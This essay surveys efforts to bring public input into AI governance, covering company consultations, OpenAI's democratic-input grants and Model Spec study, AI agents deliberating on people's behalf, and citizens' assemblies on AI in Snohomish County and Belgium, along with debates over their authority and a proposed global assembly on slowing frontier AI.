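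Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's later discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. These people have thought about ethics for much longer than a typical Polis participant, but they are not a sample of the public.

### OpenAI's grants for democratic input

In May 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a program that gave ten teams $100,000 each to invent methods for turning public input into rules for AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and summarizes what the teams learned.

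Generative Social Choice addresses how to represent people who disagree, a problem the Polis score leaves unsolved. Its method produces a short list of statements in which each view gets space in proportion to its support. If five statements are to represent 100 people, any 20 who share a view should get a statement that reflects it. A language model drafts candidate statements and predicts how much each person would agree with them, based on what that person has already said. In the Polis example, the 300 people who mostly reject statement X would get about three statements out of ten, instead of a veto over X.

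The team used mathematical theory to design a method that guarantees this kind of representation, but the guarantee depends on how accurately the language model predicts what people would agree with. The output is a list of conflicting positions. That is a fair summary of opinion, but to turn it into a constitution, someone still has to decide which positions the chatbot should follow.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for common ground instead. Participants discussed how an AI assistant should handle a sensitive subject, AI helped turn their views into policy clauses, experts chose among the clauses, and participants voted on the result. Among American participants, every guideline, including those on vaccine information, won more than 72% support from Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. This is stronger evidence of agreement than the Polis result, because Americans are known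 to be divided on vaccines. But a few people in every session thought it wrong to limit which questions an assistant can answer, and majority voting left them with rules they strongly opposed.

A third team, Inclusive.AI, let participants spread voting tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt, whereas Polis counts mild and strong preferences equally. Participants thought methods were fairer and more democratic when they recorded strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

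Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI suggests that companies may need to ask frequently and also look for more fundamental values that change less. But many participants may have had no firm opinion to begin with, as Converse found on other subjects. If so, asking them more often would mostly add noise, and giving them information and time to think would work better.

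Some teams found that the people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with little internet access. A Rappler team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in major Filipino languages.

### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI set up a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its models. The team's main published work concerns the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States.

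Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' rankings about 80% of the time, with the largest gaps on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

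The 80% figure probably makes the Model Spec look better than it is. If the figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50%. The model doing the ranking had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with participants fairly often even without the Model Spec.

Concrete examples are a better test than general principles, because people who all want a chatbot to be "objective" can still disagree about whether a particular answer is. But participants judged each example by itself. OpenAI says that they assessed erotica without considering children's safety, and that more time for deliberation would help. These were first reactions to well-chosen cases, and OpenAI did not ask participants afterwards whether they supported the changes it inferred from their reactions.

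OpenAI's researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes included revisions to the guidelines on generating political content. Proposals to change higher-ranking rules were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users and developers cannot override.

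OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company is still investing in collective alignment, but that its own staff approve the final text. Public input has changed a governing document at both companies, but each company decides which input to use.

### AI agents as stand-ins for participants

All these methods take people's time, and companies make far more decisions than any group of volunteers could follow. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. They had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents. In another, the participant joined the discussion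 directly. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the first two about equally fair. However, "taking part directly" meant talking to four AI agents that played other members of the public, so the experiment did not compare agents with human deliberation. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, and participants split evenly on whether they would prefer that or an agent.

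Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of this change may be inconsistency, because no control group answered twice without discussion or an agent in between. The gap between the two figures is more informative and suggests that people reconsider slightly more when they have to argue for themselves.

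Agents can also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier trials with simulated people, the agents wrote general policy statements and agreed at the first opportunity every time. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which made real disagreement possible.

The most worrying result comes from 5,947 further simulated discussions, in which the researchers varied the agents' instructions at random. Agents moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Speaking later and running on Anthropic's Claude instead of one of four rival models also helped. In the experiment with real people, those with less cooperative agents liked being represented by an agent more, relative to speaking for themselves. People would therefore have a reason and an inclination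 to make their agents stubborn, and those who knew how to write the instructions would gain influence at the expense of those who did not.

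## Citizens' assemblies on AI and the authority of their recommendations

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals, as the Polis participants did, but they also question experts and argue with one another before they vote. Advocates think the results deserve real influence over policy, and some would give an assembly a role in deciding how fast companies develop AI. Detailed accounts exist of two assemblies on AI, in Snohomish County, Washington, and in Belgium.

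### From the lottery to the vote

Sortition, or choosing members by lottery, usually takes two draws. Organizers first mail invitations to thousands of random addresses. They then draw the members from the people who accept, using quotas so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

The quotas are necessary because few people accept invitations. The Belgian panel's organizers invited 16,200 people, and 1,170 (7.2%) accepted, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). They sent half the invitations to people in poorer circumstances, who are less likely to accept, and gave young people extra places. In the final group of 60, 47% had some higher education, fairly close to the target of 41%. But quotas only work for traits that organizers can measure in advance,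 and the people who accepted may still have been unusually interested in politics or AI.

Members then hear from experts and other witnesses who know the subject. The members draft recommendations in small groups, comment on each other's drafts and vote. Organizers often require well over half the vote for a recommendation to pass, so that a narrow majority cannot speak for the whole assembly.

A citizens' assembly produces written recommendations rather than percentages. A poll can show that most people want more regulation, whereas an assembly can propose requiring a county employee to check any algorithm's decision that harms a resident. A legislator could turn that proposal into law with little work. But a list of approved recommendations does not show how many people outside the assembly would accept them.

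### Snohomish County, 2026

Snohomish County has about 870,000 residents and is part of the Seattle metropolitan area. In 2025 local journalists reported that city officials in the region were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. Their reports helped persuade county council members to support an assembly on how the county itself should use AI. Civic Genius, a program of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly. According to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organizers mailed 15,000 letters and used software to select a representative group of 40.

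Of the 40 people, 32 came on the first day and 29 voted at the end, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a company whose chief executive was one of the witnesses. The participants met over three weekends in May and June 2026 and received $500 each for about 40 hours of work.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the meetings. On the first weekend, members heard from witnesses and studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including license plate readers and a system that suggests questions to 911 operators. The length of the list surprised several members. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an AI phone system that did not recognize the urgency. They then posted draft recommendations on the walls for others to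 criticize. On the third weekend, they edited the drafts and voted anonymously by phone. Each recommendation needed 80% support to pass.

Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that the assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. Members said the county should tell residents when they are dealing with AI, including when staff use it to answer their emails. They also said humans should make all final decisions and residents should have legal recourse if their data leaks. They wanted regular audits, more frequent for riskier systems, and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem.

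A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed one more to pass. Jessica Rhodes, a member who was strongly against AI, said the county could not realistically pay for an AI system and also keep every employee whose work it did. The final report lists proposals that won between 50% and 80% separately, as having "broad support", which is sensible because one member's vote is very weak evidence of what the county's residents want.

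Some members changed their views. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to see its value for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived hoping to help the county get the most out of AI, gave more thought to its social effects. These anecdotes are much weaker evidence of the effect of deliberation than surveys with a control group.

The council had passed a resolution in 2025 supporting the assembly and promising to receive its recommendations formally. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, it had also agreed to respond to them. Members presented their report on July 8, 2026, and the council recognized their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Recognition does not oblige the council to adopt any of the recommendations. Jared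 Mead, a council member who had co-sponsored the resolution, told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt every recommendation, but that it would be disappointing if the council just filed them away.

### The Belgian panel, 2024

In the first half of 2024, Belgium chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Its foreign ministry used the occasion to hold a citizens' panel on AI, organized with help from the consultancy Missions Publiques.

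| | Snohomish County | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 selected, 29 voted | 60 selected, 3 dropped out |
| Length | Three weekends | Three weekends |
| Payment per member | $500 | €320 |
| Question | How the county should use AI | How AI should develop in Europe |
| Result | 35 recommendations | Nine key messages |
| Official reply | Formal recognition by the council | Comments at a ceremony and a promise to pass the report on |

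The Belgian organizers asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations because they worried that technical details would soon be out of date. The panel wanted schools to teach children about AI and the EU to lead on global agreements. It called for action on deepfakes and AI's environmental harms, and for humans to keep control of important decisions. It also suggested exploring some concrete measures, such as paying artists when AI draws on their work. Members approved all nine of the panel's messages almost unanimously.

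One of the Belgian messages was that AI should help workers without replacing them. The Snohomish assembly narrowly failed to pass a similar proposal. Belgians may feel more strongly about jobs, but their message also named no employer and left open who would pay. The more a recommendation would require of someone, the harder it probably is to get 80% of people to support it.

The panel members' average trust in AI also rose, from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union presents this as proof that citizen panels transform people's attitudes, but there was no control group, and the choice of witnesses may have contributed to the rise.

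### Why anyone else should defer to an assembly

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who did not deliberate have no good reason to defer to the few who did. A lottery may make members resemble the public when they arrive, but by the end they have heard evidence and changed their minds, and everyone else has not. A Snohomish resident who thinks that AI should never replace a county department may know that the members resembled the county's population, but cannot tell from this whether attending the same three weekends would have led him or her to join the 23 in favor or the six who were not. Residents also cannot vote the members out. If the assembly's decision were binding, residents would have to accept it anyway, which Lafont calls blind deference.

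*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), a reply to critics, distinguishes political blind deference from the informational and reflective kinds. In practice, an assembly that publishes its evidence and reasons gives outsiders more information but still no control over the result.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, defends a larger role for assemblies in *Open Democracy*. Landemore sees assembly members as representatives chosen by lottery instead of election. Everyone has an equal chance of selection, whereas elections favor people with money, connections or ambition. Citizens already defer to elected legislators on bills they have never read, so deferring to an assembly need not be more blind. Lafont rejects the idea that assembly members are "citizen-representatives" and compares it to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. The comparison seems harsh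 for a group that includes people who disagree. But Lafont has a point about accountability, because unlike legislators who want another term, assembly members don't have to face the voters.

*Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) offers another reply, which is to pair a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one so that the public could scrutinize a proposal before it became law. This answers much of the objection, but only because the assembly would no longer decide alone.

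Many supporters want assemblies only to advise. Doug Linkhart, president of the National Civic League, told KNKX that the aim was to get input that could be useful. An advisory assembly doesn't require anyone to defer to it. A council can adopt a recommendation because it finds the reasons convincing, and voters who disagree can punish the council. Both the Snohomish and Belgian assemblies were advisory, so Lafont's objection has little force against them. But when an assembly only advises, choosing its members by lottery gives its recommendations less authority than it may seem to. A good idea from an assembly deserves adoption for the same reasons as a good idea from anyone else, although its support among a varied group is some evidence that other people could accept it too.

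### Who sets the question and picks the witnesses

An advisory assembly can still mislead if officials shape the result and present it as the will of the people. Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the Belgian panel of this in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They observed its sessions and concluded that it served to build support for existing policies that favored big technology companies.

The panel's question assumed that AI would keep developing, so the panel's scope did not include whether it should. The organizers provided no initial briefing, but their list of suggested books and films included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. Most seriously, the organizers thought that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions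 and changed the experts chosen for the last one to "re-balance" this. Choosing evidence in response to the opinions that members are forming undermines the whole exercise and makes the rise in trust very hard to interpret.

The case that the panel merely endorsed existing policy is weaker. In its report, the panel warned that AI monopolies could endanger democracy and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training, neither of which obviously benefits the technology industry. A statement published by Press Club also acknowledged that the EU's AI Act did not sufficiently address the panel's concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

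Petit and Oleart found similar problems in a 2023 European Commission panel on virtual worlds, which also met for three sessions. The organizers showed members a promotional video in which the carmaker Renault praised its own use of the technology, but presented no critical view. Only one of the final recommendations mentioned binding legislation.

In Snohomish County, members complained that facilitators kept steering them away from the environmental effects of data centers. The organizers replied that they had to focus on the assigned question and on what the county directly controlled. That is reasonable, since an assembly that discusses everything is likely to produce recommendations as general as the Belgian ones. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them as an appendix. Letting members add to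 the agenda and call some of their own witnesses would make it harder for organizers to control the outcome.

The county executive's office also kept county staff from taking part, saying it wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Members therefore wrote rules for county staff without being able to question them. Nate Nehring, the council member who sponsored the resolution, had recommended sending staff from the IT department. Staff could have answered questions about what was workable without having a say in the recommendations.

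### Difficulty, speed and cost

Members of a citizens' assembly don't become experts on AI in three weekends. One group in Snohomish County proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. Neither figure makes much sense for every system, because a mistake in a translated leaflet matters less than one in an emergency call. In Belgium, a few members doubted that they knew enough about economics to contribute usefully on it. One member was still asking what the metaverse was during the last working session on virtual worlds.

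It is fairer to compare an assembly's members with the people who would otherwise decide. Mead said that the assembly's members probably knew more about AI than any of the council members who would vote on their recommendations. Assemblies suit some questions better than others. Ordinary people can judge whether a resident should be able to appeal an algorithm's decision, but measuring how often the algorithm is wrong requires specialists. The Belgian organizers made roughly this distinction, though they took it too far by leaving out any explanation of how AI works.

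Assemblies are slow compared with AI development. The Belgian organizers sent invitations in January 2024 and presented the results in May. In Snohomish County, about a year passed between the council's resolution and the final report. But timing can matter more than speed. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel first met, so even a much faster panel would have been too late to influence the main decision. The Snohomish assembly's proposed oversight board is a sensible response because it could apply the assembly's principles to systems that do not exist yet.

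Cost is a smaller obstacle for a single assembly than for frequent ones. Members were paid only about $14,500 in total in Snohomish County and €18,000 in Belgium. Organizers also pay for facilitators, mailings, child care and sometimes hotels. Five foundations supported the Snohomish assembly, so it does not show that a county would spend its own money on one. Relying on donors also gives them some influence over which questions get an assembly.

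### Whether governments act on the results

The Belgian panel explicitly asked for follow-up. A foreign ministry official promised to pass its work on to politicians, and representatives of the Belgian government and EU institutions commented on it at a ceremony. AGE Platform's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying "we should ensure we leave no one behind". This was already one of the panel's slogans, and repeating it did not commit the Commission to any action.

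Petit and Oleart conclude that the organizers never meant the panel's work to serve a concrete policy objective. This is hard to check because the nine messages are vague. If the EU invests more in AI research, for instance, it may be following the panel or doing what it had already planned. The Snohomish recommendations are much easier to follow up, because anyone can find out whether the county discloses its use of AI in emails or has set up an oversight board. A government that is serious about an assembly could commit in advance to answering each recommendation by a set date, with reasons for any it rejects. That would leave the decision with elected officials but make it harder for them to quietly ignore the result.

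### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has also proposed a far more ambitious assembly, together with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China are stuck in races that none of them can safely quit on its own. They say an assembly that represented the world's population and was independent of them could help them slow down together.

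The argument rests on a model from game theory called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer a share of the stag, and hunt hares only for fear that the others will. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two companies, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it should slow down only if p is above 75%. With five companies that decide independently, each would have to be about 93% likely to slow down, because the slowdown fails if any one of them races. Better assurance that the others will slow down can therefore make a large difference without any threat of punishment.

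Assurance would not be enough if a company preferred racing ahead while the others slowed down. If that outcome were worth 5, for example, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang think the stag hunt fits better because a temporary lead might end in ruin for everyone, including the company in front. They point out that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace, and Elon Musk agreed. Their statements are encouraging but weak evidence, since a company that hoped to race ahead alone would also want its rivals to slow down. Leaders who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would also put a higher value on being first.

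Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which would help with verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage, using risk thresholds the companies set, are unlikely to reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

An assembly could plausibly help set those thresholds, because how much risk to accept is partly a question of values. It is much less suited to verifying that companies comply. Its members could not tell whether a company was secretly training a more powerful model, so they would depend on the same evaluators whose credibility was in doubt. They could question the evaluators in public and judge their independence, but detecting a violation would still take inspectors with technical skills and continuous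 access.

Keeping the assembly independent of governments would also be difficult. China would have to allow a genuine lottery, and the United States would have to believe that the Chinese members could speak freely. If 100 members were drawn in proportion to population, about 17 would come from China and four from the United States, which American politicians might find hard to accept. Lafont's objection is also stronger here, because there is no elected world parliament to check the assembly's decisions. The members might not choose to slow AI down, either. The Belgian panel worried about AI's risks but also wanted Europe to invest heavily and catch up.

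The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with more modest aims, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its supporters include Missions Publiques and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. The campaign held events in Geneva in July 2026 and later published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue. In September it began workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.
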